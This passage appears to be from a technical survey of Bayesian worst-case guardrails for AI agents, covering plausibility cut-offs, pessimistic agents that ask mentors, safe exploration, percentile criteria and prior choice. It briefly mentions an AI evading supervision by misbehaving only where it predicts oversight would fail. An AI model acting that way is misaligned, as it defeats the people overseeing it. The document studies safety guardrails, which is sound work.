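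Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the worst plausible harm probability was higher than the true one. The agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes with rejections and explosions turned off. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative for any α above about 0.001. At larger values of α, the actual frequency was far above this minimum.

The overestimates came mostly from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. This is probably because a small, arbitrary set of lists makes most arms look ordinary, so the guardrail overrates the risk of the safest arms and underrates the risk of the most dangerous. A high overall rate of overestimation is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a guardrail has to be right about the arms that are likely to explode.

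### Why more data may not help

Over-caution may not fade as the agent learns. In the bandit it sometimes can, because all ten arms depend on the same hidden list, so pulling one arm can provide evidence about the others. But suppose the only permitted arm has ones at positions 3 and 7. Its rewards depend only on those two entries of the hidden list, so the agent would learn nothing about the other eight, even after a million pulls. An arm with ones at three of those eight positions would stay forbidden at C = 0.1, even if it were harmless.

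The problem is worse when a theory predicts disaster from a single untried action. Suppose the guardrail in the folder example considers another theory, "tripwire", whose prior is a thousandth of the prior of "disused". It makes the same predictions as "disused", except that it predicts deleting the folder will set off a script that wipes the whole server. The two theories give every entry in the access log the same probability, so the posterior of "tripwire" stays at a thousandth of the posterior of "disused", whether the log covers ten days or ten years. Any evidence that raises the posterior of "disused" therefore raises the posterior of "tripwire" by the same factor.

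Only deleting the folder could show which of the two theories is right. If "tripwire" is in the plausible set, the guardrail forbids the deletion, so it never gets that evidence. A person would probably dismiss "tripwire" as far-fetched, but the guardrail can exclude it only through the prior or the cut-off.

An agent that ignored every such theory would have the opposite problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Because an untried action could be excellent or disastrous, the agent has reason both to try it and to avoid it. Without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee a good result.

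### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter used theories like "tripwire" to build a safety guarantee. Their agent seeks reward and judges each plan by the least reward that any theory in its beta set predicts. Let μ (mu) be the true theory, w(μ) its prior, and E any event that has never happened. They construct a pessimistic twin of μ, called μ_E, which agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. They assume that real rewards are always slightly above zero, so no outcome could look worse to the agent than the one μ_E predicts after E.

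The proof compares the posterior of the twin with that of the true theory:

1. As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. The posterior of μ_E therefore stays at a fixed fraction of the posterior of μ. This fraction, c_E, is the prior of μ_E divided by the prior of μ.
2. The posterior of μ probably never falls far below its prior, by the same stock-price argument that supports the alpha rule. The posterior of μ_E therefore has a floor too.
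3. If β is close enough to 1, this floor is high enough to keep μ_E in the beta set.
4. Any plan that would cause E now has a worst case of zero reward. The agent chooses a plan with a better worst case. If every plan has a worst case of zero, it asks a mentor, such as a trusted human, to choose the action.

The result is a bound that holds over the agent's whole lifetime:

Probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c_E × w(μ))

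The mentor may still cause E. The theorem also requires μ_E to be among the theories the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every theory that a program can compute within certain time and memory limits, and restricting E to events that a program can recognise within similar limits.

The guarantee doesn't require anyone to define the catastrophe in advance, and it covers even catastrophes that people would not recognise at the time. But it requires β to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and its twin is a thousand times less probable, as it would be if describing E took ten extra bits of program. With β at 0.95, the bound is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. For the bound to reach 99%, β has to be 0.9999999.

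Cohen and Hutter sum up their results as "pessimists respect precedent". Their proof applies to any unprecedented event E, whether or not it is harmful. The agent avoids installing the first useful update just as it avoids causing the first server wipe, because for each there is a twin theory in which the new event ruins everything. The designers therefore don't have to specify what counts as a catastrophe, but the agent can't exempt harmless new events.

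A guardrail with the alpha rule has the same problem, except that the pessimistic theories predict certain harm instead of zero reward. Take the earlier example of a true theory 100 bits long, where each extra bit halves the prior and α has to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. Suppose the true theory eventually holds half of the posterior. A pessimistic twin then stays in the plausible set if its description is at most about 105 bits longer than the true theory's. The guardrail would therefore keep blocking the first occurrence of any event that takes up to 105 bits to describe, which is more than the 100 bits needed to describe the whole world.

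### The cost of caution in larger simulations

The bandit is tiny, and the theorem concerns an ideal agent that nobody can build. Ni, Derman and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on standard robot simulations in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn reward from a fixed set of recorded data, without trying any actions itself. Its designers usually discourage it from choosing actions that the data don't cover.

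The simplest example is a bandit with two arms. The data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. Several learned models make predictions about both arms, and these differ about ten times as much for the unknown arm as for the known one. If the designers penalize these differences heavily enough, the agent stays with the known arm forever. Without the penalty, the agent tries the unknown arm for a while and then commits to whichever arm looks better. This agent loses a little if the unknown arm is worse but gains a lot if that arm is much better.

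For the robot tasks, the researchers trained 100 models on the recorded data and treated them as an approximate posterior. They then varied the size of the penalty. Higher scores are better:

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping (12 tasks) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running and hopping (9 tasks) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
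| D4RL handling objects (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| D4RL four-legged robot in a maze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the twelve D4RL running and hopping tasks, a mild penalty barely reduced the average score, while the heaviest reduced it by more than a quarter. The effect varied widely between tasks, and on one hopping task a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Heavy penalties lowered scores most when the recorded data came from poor behaviour and so often lacked the best actions.

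These results probably overstate the cost of caution somewhat. Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the agent without a penalty and kept most of them fixed when they added the penalty. The best cautious method by other researchers averaged more than theirs on both sets of running and hopping tasks, 83.6 against 80.1 and 73.3 against 64.7. The scores also measure performance rather than harm, and a penalty for disagreement is milder than a veto by the worst model. But the results do show that the right amount of caution varies widely from task to task, which is a problem for a guardrail that must use one cut-off for everything.

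### Asking a mentor

A mentor can break the deadlock by taking an action that the agent would not risk. If the mentor deletes the folder and the server survives, the posterior probability of the "tripwire" hypothesis drops to zero, and the guardrail can allow similar deletions in future. Bengio and colleagues suggest that having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour is a plausible way to limit over-caution.

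Cohen and Hutter give their agent a rule for when to ask its mentor. At each step, the agent samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor according to their posteriors, then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent asks more often when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own cautious plan.

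They prove that the probability of asking tends to zero, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In one example, the agent does better than a mentor who picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1.

But the agent still can't go far beyond what the mentor shows it. If β is high enough, and under a technical condition, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. A useful action that no mentor tries can stay blocked forever. The results also hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long it takes for the agent's questions to become rare. Cohen and Hutter explain that nobody can guarantee a limit on lost reward in fully general environments, because some contain inescapable traps.

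In the restaurant simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions (± 53) over 32,768 steps. Clients made requests on only about 12,300 of those steps, so the imitator asked on about 4% of the occasions when it had a decision to make. No clients quit. A client would have quit once the recommendations fitted some other set of tastes a hundred times better than the client's own.

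One run also shows how a low α makes the imitator more likely to ask. After 1,000 steps, the leading model gave one recommendation a probability of 0.22, and another model gave it 0.11. The second model was about four million times less probable than the leader, but it was still in the plausible set, so the imitator used 0.11 and left more probability for asking.

A few questions were enough in this simulation, for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The models differed only in twelve numbers, each with three possible values, and the travel agent's ordinary answers provided evidence about all twelve. None of the models resembled "tripwire", which differs from its rival only on an action that a careful mentor might never take.

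With fewer assumptions, an algorithm must ask for help much more often. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter, who set no limit on how long the questions take to become rare. However, if standard methods could learn how the mentor acts in a setting without catastrophes, an algorithm can bring both its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor close to zero over a long enough run.

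The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lets an agent act alone only if its situation closely resembles one in which a mentor has already approved the same action. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. The method needs a measure of similarity under which similar situations carry similar risks. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure that compared only the spots' sizes would mislead the agent.

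The number of questions also grows steeply with the number of features that describe a situation. For n features and T steps, the limit on questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions with one feature, but more than 500,000 with ten. An agent on the internet would need far more than ten features, so under this limit it might ask about almost everything for a very long time.

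### Testing doubtful theories safely

Sometimes a guardrail can rule out an alarming theory without taking the action in question. In the folder example, waiting another twenty days without seeing a read would rule out "monthly", the theory with the payroll job, at no risk. Renaming the folder for a month would be a further test, because a program that needed the folder would fail visibly and an administrator could restore the name.

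Safe exploration applies this idea more generally. The agent chooses actions that are safe under every plausible theory but whose outcomes the theories predict differently. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a practical version for machines with continuous movements. Finding the worst case over all possible models of such a machine is intractable, so their method samples a finite number of models and requires the agent to satisfy the safety constraints under all of them. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the agent probably remains safe throughout learning and reaches near-optimal behaviour with a finite amount of data. The method worked in simulation and on real robots.

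This guarantee is much more practical than one that holds only in the long run, but it relies on the regularity conditions. Such conditions usually limit how abruptly an action's effects can change, so a robot that moves safely at one speed can infer something about a slightly higher speed. "Tripwire" breaks this pattern, because deleting the folder has a drastic effect that no similar action reveals. Sampling models also makes the agent less cautious, partly by leaving out improbable theories. If a theory has a posterior of 0.001, a hundred independent draws have only about a 10% chance of including it.

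Tests are also slow to refute theories that predict only occasional harm. Suppose one theory predicts that an action has a 1% chance of causing harm, and a rival theory predicts no chance. A hundred harmless trials reduce the probability of the first theory relative to the second by a factor of only about 2.7. If the true risk is 1%, a hundred trials have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

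### When the guardrail rejects every action

Mentors are not always available and some tests take too long, so the guardrail needs a fallback for when it rejects every action. In the bandit, the agent stopped and lost only reward. But a car that stops responding at high speed may crash.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. They trained a small language model in a driving simulator to predict whether an action would make a later crash unavoidable, and to steer away from danger. When this model drove the car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison system with full access to the simulator's internal state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%.

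Pandya and colleagues also used their guardrail to supervise other language models and compared it with one that could only stop the car. The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate because it ended the run before the crash, but its cars reached the goal no more often than cars without a guardrail. Adding a separately trained recovery driver barely helped, because the stop-only monitor looked just one step ahead and often intervened too late. They avoided this problem in their own guardrail by training the monitor and the recovery driver together.

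Their monitor wrongly flagged only about 1% of the actions after which the car could still have stayed safe. But it detected only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery driver could not save the car, because it overestimated that driver's abilities. The method also requires a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs, which many tasks for AI agents lack.

A worst-case guardrail may also reject its own fallback if it checks the fallback against the same set of plausible theories. Stopping and steering away are actions too, and a wide enough set will contain, for each of them, a theory in which it leads to disaster. The designer then has to exempt the fallback from the check and trust it for reasons other than the worst-case guarantee.

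## Counting hypotheses singly or by total weight

Which theories count as plausible also depends on how finely the designer has divided them. In the folder example, "monthly" had a posterior of 0.25 and didn't specify which of the thirty days the payroll job reads the folder. The designer could instead have entered a separate theory for each day, each with a prior of 0.01. Ten days without a read would rule out ten of these theories and leave the other twenty with posteriors of 0.0125 each. Those posteriors still sum to 0.25, and if each theory gives the deletion a harm probability of 0.2, the danger is the same as before. But with α at 0.05, the alpha rule keeps "monthly" in the plausible set and excludes all twenty daily theories. With C at 0.1, the guardrail therefore rejects the deletion if the designer entered "monthly" but accepts it if the designer entered the daily theories.

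### One danger in a thousand pieces

A much lower α does not fix this problem. Suppose a safe theory with a harm probability of 0.001 holds 90% of the posterior, and a dangerous theory with a harm probability of 0.9 holds 10%. With α at 0.001, the dangerous theory easily passes the alpha test if it is counted as one theory. If the designer instead splits it into 1,000 variants of 0.01% each, the first variant makes up only about 0.00011 of the running total, so it fails, and so do the rest. The same happens if the designer splits it into any 112 or more equal parts.

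| Rule, with C = 0.03 | Danger as one theory | Danger as 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, 0.001 | Reject | Accept |
| Product | Reject | Accept |
| Average harm probability | Reject (0.091) | Reject (0.091) |

The alpha rule can exclude far more than 10% of the posterior. If the safe theory had only 1% of the posterior and a million dangerous variants shared the other 99% equally, the safe theory would still rank first. Each variant's weight would be at most about a ten-thousandth of the running total, so the plausible set would contain only the safe theory.

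The beta rule always excludes less than 1 − β of the posterior, because its set holds more than β. Within that limit, it has the same weakness. Suppose β is 0.85, one safe theory has a posterior of 0.5, and 400 other safe theories have 0.001 each. A theory that predicts danger has the remaining 0.10, so it ranks second and the guardrail includes it. If the designer divides that theory into 1,000 equal variants, they rank last, and the guardrail excludes them all because the running total passes 0.85 after the large safe theory and 351 of the small ones. With β above 0.9, the set would have to include at least some of the variants, however finely the designer divided the theory.

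Splitting a safe theory into many variants causes the opposite error. With α at 0.005, a dangerous theory with a posterior of 0.001 is excluded if one safe theory has all the remaining probability. But if 10,000 safe variants share that probability equally, the dangerous theory is the most probable one and can block the action.

None of this contradicts the alpha rule's guarantee, which depends on the prior of the true theory. If the true theory is one of 1,000 equal variants, its prior is a thousandth of the group's, and α has to be a thousand times smaller. But the designer can't determine from the data how fine a description to use. Bengio and colleagues even allow the same theory to appear several times under different labels. In their slot-machine simulation, if no arm has a one at the fifth position, two hidden lists that differ only there make identical predictions. The alpha rule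 still counts them as two theories, each with half of their combined posterior.

### Theories on a continuous scale

Many theories contain a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a disk's failure rate. Each exact value then typically has a probability of zero, so no single theory can pass a minimum or start a running total. Statisticians instead use probability density, the probability per unit of the quantity. The beta rule then becomes a highest-density region, which they build by adding the values with the highest density first until the region holds the share of the posterior they want.

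The highest-density region depends on the scale. Suppose the average time between disk failures is somewhere from 1 to 100 years, and the posterior is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of it lies between 1 and 10 years and half between 10 and 100. Measured in years, the density is highest at the short end, because the first half covers 9 years and the second covers 90. The 50% highest-density region is therefore 1 to 10 years. Measured in failures per year, the same posterior runs from 0.01 to 1, and its density is again highest at the low end. The 50% region is now 0.01 to 0.1 failures per year, or 10 to 100 years between failures, so the two regions share only the 10-year endpoint.

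If an action relies on the disk for a year and any failure counts as harm, the worst plausible harm probability is 63% for the first analyst and 9.5% for the second. At C = 0.1, the analysts reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. With 90% regions, the figures are 63% and 47%. Converting years to months would make no difference, because it changes every density by the same factor. The problem remains if a computer replaces the range with a grid of separate values, because equal steps in years and equal steps in failures per year space those values differently at the dangerous end.

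### Adding up the dangerous theories

A guardrail can avoid ranking single theories altogether. It adds up the posteriors of all the theories that put the risk above the threshold, and compares the total with a plausibility cut-off ε (epsilon):

Reject if [the sum of P(τ | D) over all theories τ with P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) > C] > ε

In the example with the 10% danger, the total is 0.10 whether the danger is one theory or a thousand. The proof that such a division never matters is short:

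1. Replace a theory that has posterior p with variants whose posteriors add up to p and which all give the same harm probability as the original.
2. If that harm probability is above C, the original contributed p to the total, and the variants together contribute p as well.
3. If it is at or below C, neither the original nor the variants contribute anything.
4. The other theories keep their posteriors, so the total and the verdict stay the same.

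On a continuous scale, the total weight is the probability that the quantity lies in the dangerous range. For the disk, that range is less than about 9.5 years between failures, which is the same as more than about 0.105 failures per year. Its posterior probability is 49% on either scale.

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) call a risk measure "law-invariant" if it depends only on how probable each value of the result is, regardless of how many theories produce that value. The average is law-invariant, and so is the worst case over every theory with a posterior above zero. The alpha and beta rules fall between these two but are not law-invariant.

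The proof covers only variants that give the same probability of harm. Suppose instead that the company can restore the deleted folder unless the payroll job runs within the next four days. Harm is then certain under four of the twenty daily theories and impossible under the other sixteen. As a single theory, "monthly" still has a harm probability of 0.2, so at C = 0.1 it adds 0.25 to the total. Divided by day, it adds only 4 × 0.0125, or 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the guardrail rejects the deletion if "monthly" is a single theory and accepts it if "monthly" is divided by day. The designer still has to decide what a theory should leave to chance. If every theory fully determines what will happen, each harm probability is 0 or 1, the total equals the average harm probability, and C no longer matters.

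### What the total guarantees

If the guardrail accepts an action, the posterior probability that the action's true harm probability exceeds C is at most ε. This guarantee holds on average over the prior. If many worlds each had a true theory drawn at random from the prior, then among those that produced the same data, accepting the action would be a mistake in at most a fraction ε of them.

In any particular world, the guardrail can be wrong every time. With ε at 0.01, for example, "tripwire" is too improbable to block the deletion on its own. If it is true, the guardrail lets the agent wipe the server. The alpha rule's guarantee, by contrast, holds whichever hypothesis is true, as long as that hypothesis has a large enough prior.

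The total-weight rule can also provide that stronger guarantee if ε is as small as α would have to be. The true theory's posterior then probably stays above ε, so the true theory is enough to block any action whose risk it puts above C. But such a small ε brings back the over-caution and makes it worse. If ε is one in ten thousand, a thousand variants of "tripwire", each with a posterior of one in a million, can together block an action because their total is one in a thousand. Under a fixed minimum of one in ten thousand, none of them could block it.

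### The percentile criterion

The total-weight rule closely resembles a criterion from operations research. In 2010 Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied how to plan when the probabilities in a model are themselves uncertain. Their percentile criterion chooses the plan with the highest return that the planner can promise at a given confidence level. At 95% confidence, the plan's expected return must be at least the promised return under models that together hold at least 95% of the posterior probability. A guardrail that checks whether the 95th percentile of the harm probability is at or below C is using the total-weight rule with ε at 0.05.

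Planners have often approximated this criterion with a credible region, which is a set of models that holds, say, 95% of the posterior. They then plan for the worst model in the region. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, NeurIPS 2019) showed that this is stricter than necessary, because a credible region gives guarantees about every possible plan at once and the planner will carry out only one.

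The difference can be large. Suppose 100 theories each have a posterior of 1%, and each predicts that a different one of 100 actions will be disastrous and the rest harmless. The smallest set that holds more than 95% of the posterior contains 96 theories, so a guardrail that uses the worst case over that set blocks 96 actions. The total-weight rule with ε at 0.05 blocks none, because the theories that predict disaster for any given action hold only 1% of the posterior.

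Russel and Petrik's method, RSVF, fits its set of models to the decision. It starts with a guess about how valuable each possible next state is, builds a set of models just large enough to give a safe bound for that guess, and finds the best plan against the worst model in the set. If the bound is not safe for the new plan, RSVF adds that plan's state values to its list of guesses and repeats. After 100 rounds without success, it uses credible regions instead.

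They tested a simple case with one action and five possible next states, using 200 simulated datasets and a target of 95% confidence. A method exactly as cautious as the target required would give guarantees that were too high about 5% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Petrik and Russell (2019) reported that guarantees from credible regions were never too high, while those from RSVF were too high at the intended rate of 5%. In two larger tasks, a swimmer in a river and the control of a growing population, RSVF's guarantees were tighter than those from credible regions but, like them, never too high, so RSVF was still more cautious than the target required.

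Later work reduced this excess further. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), by Behzadian and colleagues, kept credible regions but adjusted their shape and size. In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lobo, Zick and colleagues calculated a percentile directly at each step of the plan, without explicit regions. In their example, an action leads either to one of two states with a reward of 0.25 or, rarely, to a state with a reward of −1. At 80% confidence, their method could guarantee a return of 0.17, while a credible region could guarantee only 0.025.

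The gap widens with the number of states. A plan's return depends on one combination of the uncertain probabilities, but a credible region has to allow for errors in every direction. Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the region is too wide in at least one direction by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states. At 95% confidence, their formula gives about 1.9 for 5 states and 6.8 for 101.

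They also compared the returns that each method could promise with 95% confidence on models held back for testing. Higher numbers are better:

| Task | Percentile at each step | Credible region | Weighted credible region | Plan for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimmer | 68.5 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| Inventory | 458 | 370 | 454 | 461 |
| Pest control, small version | −3,102 | −5,615 | −5,290 | −3,647 |
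| Pest control | −4,577 | −6,013 | −5,408 | −6,933 |

The percentile method clearly beat both kinds of region on pest control. Its lead on the river task was within the margin of error, and planning for the average did slightly better on inventory. At 70% confidence, planning for the average also won on the river task and the larger version of pest control.

The percentile criterion is hard to compute exactly, so Lobo and colleagues use a lower bound instead. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies a similar approach to agents that keep learning as they act.

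These savings only partly carry over to a guardrail. Russel and Petrik judge a whole plan, whereas a guardrail usually judges single actions. In the example with 100 theories, if the guardrail approved all 100 actions on the same evidence and the agent took them all, one would certainly be a disaster. The total-weight rule would catch this if it judged the 100 actions as one plan, because every theory predicts a disaster somewhere in it. The guardrail can make that check only if it knows what else the agent will do.

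### The dispute over ignoring small risks

Philosophers and risk analysts have had a similar argument about the de minimis principle, which permits people to ignore a risk if it is small enough. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects some proposed cut-offs. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The highest cut-off is about 200 billion times the lowest.

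A cut-off on single outcomes has the same problem as a cut-off on single theories. Every outcome is improbable enough to ignore if it is described in enough detail. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but the probability of each payment is below the cut-off.

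Kosonen considers treating outcomes as different only if someone prefers one to the other, which resembles grouping theories by their harm probability. This fails when every level of value is improbable. If a dart can land anywhere on a board and each point has a different value, every value has a probability of zero. A more plausible version, which Kosonen calls Tail Discounting, orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small total probability at each end. The percentile criterion similarly ignores a small total probability of theories at the dangerous end.

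Kosonen argues that even the better versions violate Independence, a standard axiom of rational choice. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one option to another must keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. A person who violates it can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. This matters less for a guardrail, which only filters actions and leaves the agent to rank those that pass. The total-weight rule also has a basic consistency that the product rule lacks. If one action is at least as dangerous as another under every theory, a guardrail using the total-weight rule never accepts the first and rejects the second.

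A harder objection concerns how many risks to add together before applying the cut-off. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that the principle either permits people to ignore risks they should not ignore, such as someone's certain death, or is unusable for people with limited time and information. For example, if a lottery kills exactly one of a million people, each person's risk is one in a million, so a cut-off on individual risks could dismiss a certain death. Kosonen gives the similar example of someone firing into the air at a crowded celebration, where the bullet is very unlikely to hit any given person but likely to hit somebody.

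Adding up all the risks before applying the cut-off avoids this, but it requires knowing what all the risks are. The risk researchers Aven and Seif replied that the de minimis principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, answered that problems arise whether people apply it to risks separately or together. The guardrail faces much the same dilemma. The alpha rule can be used on a short list of theories, but it can miss a large danger that is split among many theories with low probabilities. The total-weight rule would count that danger, but it needs the probability of every theory that contributes to it.

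Other defenders change what the cut-off measures. Martin Smith, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, would ignore events that are sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. This handles the lottery well, because each person's death would be no more abnormal than anyone else's, and somebody's death is normal. A guardrail's designer, though, would need a measure of abnormality as well as a posterior. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues instead that evidence is often too coarse to give a very improbable outcome a definite probability, and that rounding down to zero is then sometimes reasonable. That would not justify dropping the thousand variants of the 10% danger, because the evidence still supports a total of 10% even if it is too coarse to separate the variants.

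### Short accounts of what could go wrong

Bengio and colleagues have a practical reason to group theories, because a complete theory of everything relevant to an action would usually be too large to work with. They hope to derive limits on harm from partial explanations, like the cautious "stories" people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. This might also remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to one complete and correct model of the world.

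A story such as "some program still needs this folder" is in effect a group of complete theories, and its posterior is the sum of theirs. If a thousand variants of one danger have a combined posterior of 10%, a cut-off is much less likely to exclude the story than to exclude any single variant. The story can also be true even if nobody has written down the correct complete theory.

But whoever writes the stories decides how to group the theories. If a story combines the 10% danger with the safe theory, its harm probability is their average, 0.091, and at C = 0.1 the guardrail allows the action. Stories can also overlap. "The payroll job needs the folder" is part of "some program needs the folder", so adding their posteriors would count the same danger twice and make a running total meaningless. A story also gives no definite probability for the data or for harm until someone decides how probable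 each theory in it is.

Stories are more useful for rejecting actions than for accepting them. Suppose a story has a posterior of 0.10 and an average harm probability of 0.9, and C is 0.03. That average requires the theories above C to hold at least about 0.09 of the posterior, even if they all make harm certain and the rest put it at exactly 0.03. If ε is 0.01, this one story is enough to reject the action. To accept an action, the guardrail has to establish that all the dangerous theories together hold at most 0.01 of the posterior, including those that no story describes, so failing to think of a dangerous story is not enough.

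## How the answer depends on the prior

To add up the dangerous theories, a guardrail needs a posterior for each one, and every posterior starts from a prior. For common events, the choice of prior soon stops mattering. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) describes a bag of 102 coins, 101 of them fair and one that always lands heads. If someone draws a coin and flips ten heads in a row, the probability that it is the trick coin is about 0.91. An analyst who wrongly believed that the bag held a million coins would put it at about 0.001. After thirty heads, that analyst and one who knew the true number of coins would both be at least 99.9% sure.

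We have no such run of observations for catastrophes. Suppose one theory puts the chance that an action wipes a server at one in a million, and a rival puts it at one in ten million. A thousand harmless actions change the ratio of the theories' probabilities by less than 0.1%, so if the second theory was a hundred times more probable at the start, it is still about a hundred times more probable afterwards. Harmless actions never change the ratio between "tripwire", which predicts disaster from a single untried deletion, and "disused". Whether a catastrophic theory passes the plausibility cut-off therefore depends almost entirely on its prior.

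Ordinary testing can't fill the gap. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists estimating probabilities too small to measure by random sampling as a separate research problem. One reason is that an AI system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where it could predict that the supervision would fail.

### The choice of programming language

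Bengio suggested favouring theories that can be written as short computer programs. The later proposal for Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also favours theories that are simpler "in some meaningful sense", and gives description length as an example. But Cohen and colleagues point out that the relative lengths of programs depend on the programming language, and that there are "no clear desiderata" for choosing one.

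Suppose "tripwire" takes ten more bits to write than "disused" in one language, so its prior is about a thousandth as large. A language for system administrators might have a ready-made command for wiping a server when a folder disappears. In that language, "tripwire" might need only two extra bits, making its prior a quarter as large as that of "disused". If these are the only two theories and α is 0.01, the alpha rule ignores "tripwire" in the first language and includes it in the second. We could not tell from any entry in the access log which language is right.

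The effect of the language has a limit. A program in one language can run in another if the programmer attaches a translator, so switching languages lengthens the program by at most the length of the translator. But with a translator of 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, two priors can differ by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. Data can eventually overcome even that difference, but only if the theories make different predictions.

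AISI lists priors for a Bayesian Scientist AI among its open problems. The questions include which language to express the prior in and how to keep hypotheses consistent, both internally and with one another.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that an AI agent's safety should be evaluated using the beliefs of its designer or a third party, rather than the agent's built-in prior, because that prior is just one part of its algorithm. The same applies to a guardrail. The total-weight rule limits how often acceptances are mistakes on average over a prior. If that prior were the guardrail's own, a guardrail that gave every catastrophe a probability of one in a trillion would look excellent.

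### Using many priors at once

A designer who can't defend any single prior can use a set of them, as in robust Bayesian statistics. George Box and Peter Huber seem to have introduced this approach independently, according to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013). The statistician applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set and reports the lowest and highest answers. A cautious guardrail would compare the highest answer, called the upper probability, with its limit.

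Such a set is often a credal set, meaning a closed and convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set includes its own boundary. Mixing never produces a new extreme, so if one distribution gives harm a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.3, every mixture of the two lies in between. A guardrail that looks for the worst theory in a plausible set is therefore already calculating an upper probability over the credal set that contains those theories' predictions and all their mixtures.

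A set of priors can produce any degree of caution between the average and the worst case, depending on how wide the set is. In the committee of twenty, one dissenter is at 80% and the rest are at 1%, so equal weights gave an average of just under 5%. If the chair considers every weighting in which the dissenter counts for up to three times as much as each other member, the highest average is 11.8%, and the committee rejects the action at C = 0.1. If the chair allows any weighting at all, the highest average is the dissenter's own 80%.

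### A small share of any other prior

The best-known set starts with a base prior and replaces a small share of it, ε, with any other prior Q:

Contaminated prior = (1 − ε) × base prior + ε × Q

Statisticians call this contamination and also write the share as ε, but it is different from the ε used as the cut-off in the total-weight rule. Huber studied such sets, and James Berger later made them a standard tool of robust Bayesian analysis. With ε at 0.01, the designer gives the base prior 99% of the weight and allows any distribution for the remaining 1%.

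Let A be the set of theories under which the proposed action is dangerous. Let p be the posterior of A under the base prior, m the average likelihood of all theories under the base prior, and L the highest likelihood of any theory in A. The highest possible posterior of A follows in four steps:

1. The base prior contributes (1 − ε) × m to the total probability of the data. A share p of this comes from A.
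2. Any part of Q outside A adds to the total without adding to A's share. The worst Q therefore lies entirely inside A.
3. Inside A, the worst Q puts everything on the theory with the highest likelihood. This adds ε × L both to A's share and to the total.
4. The upper posterior of A is A's share divided by the total:

Upper posterior of A = [(1 − ε) × p × m + ε × L] ÷ [(1 − ε) × m + ε × L]

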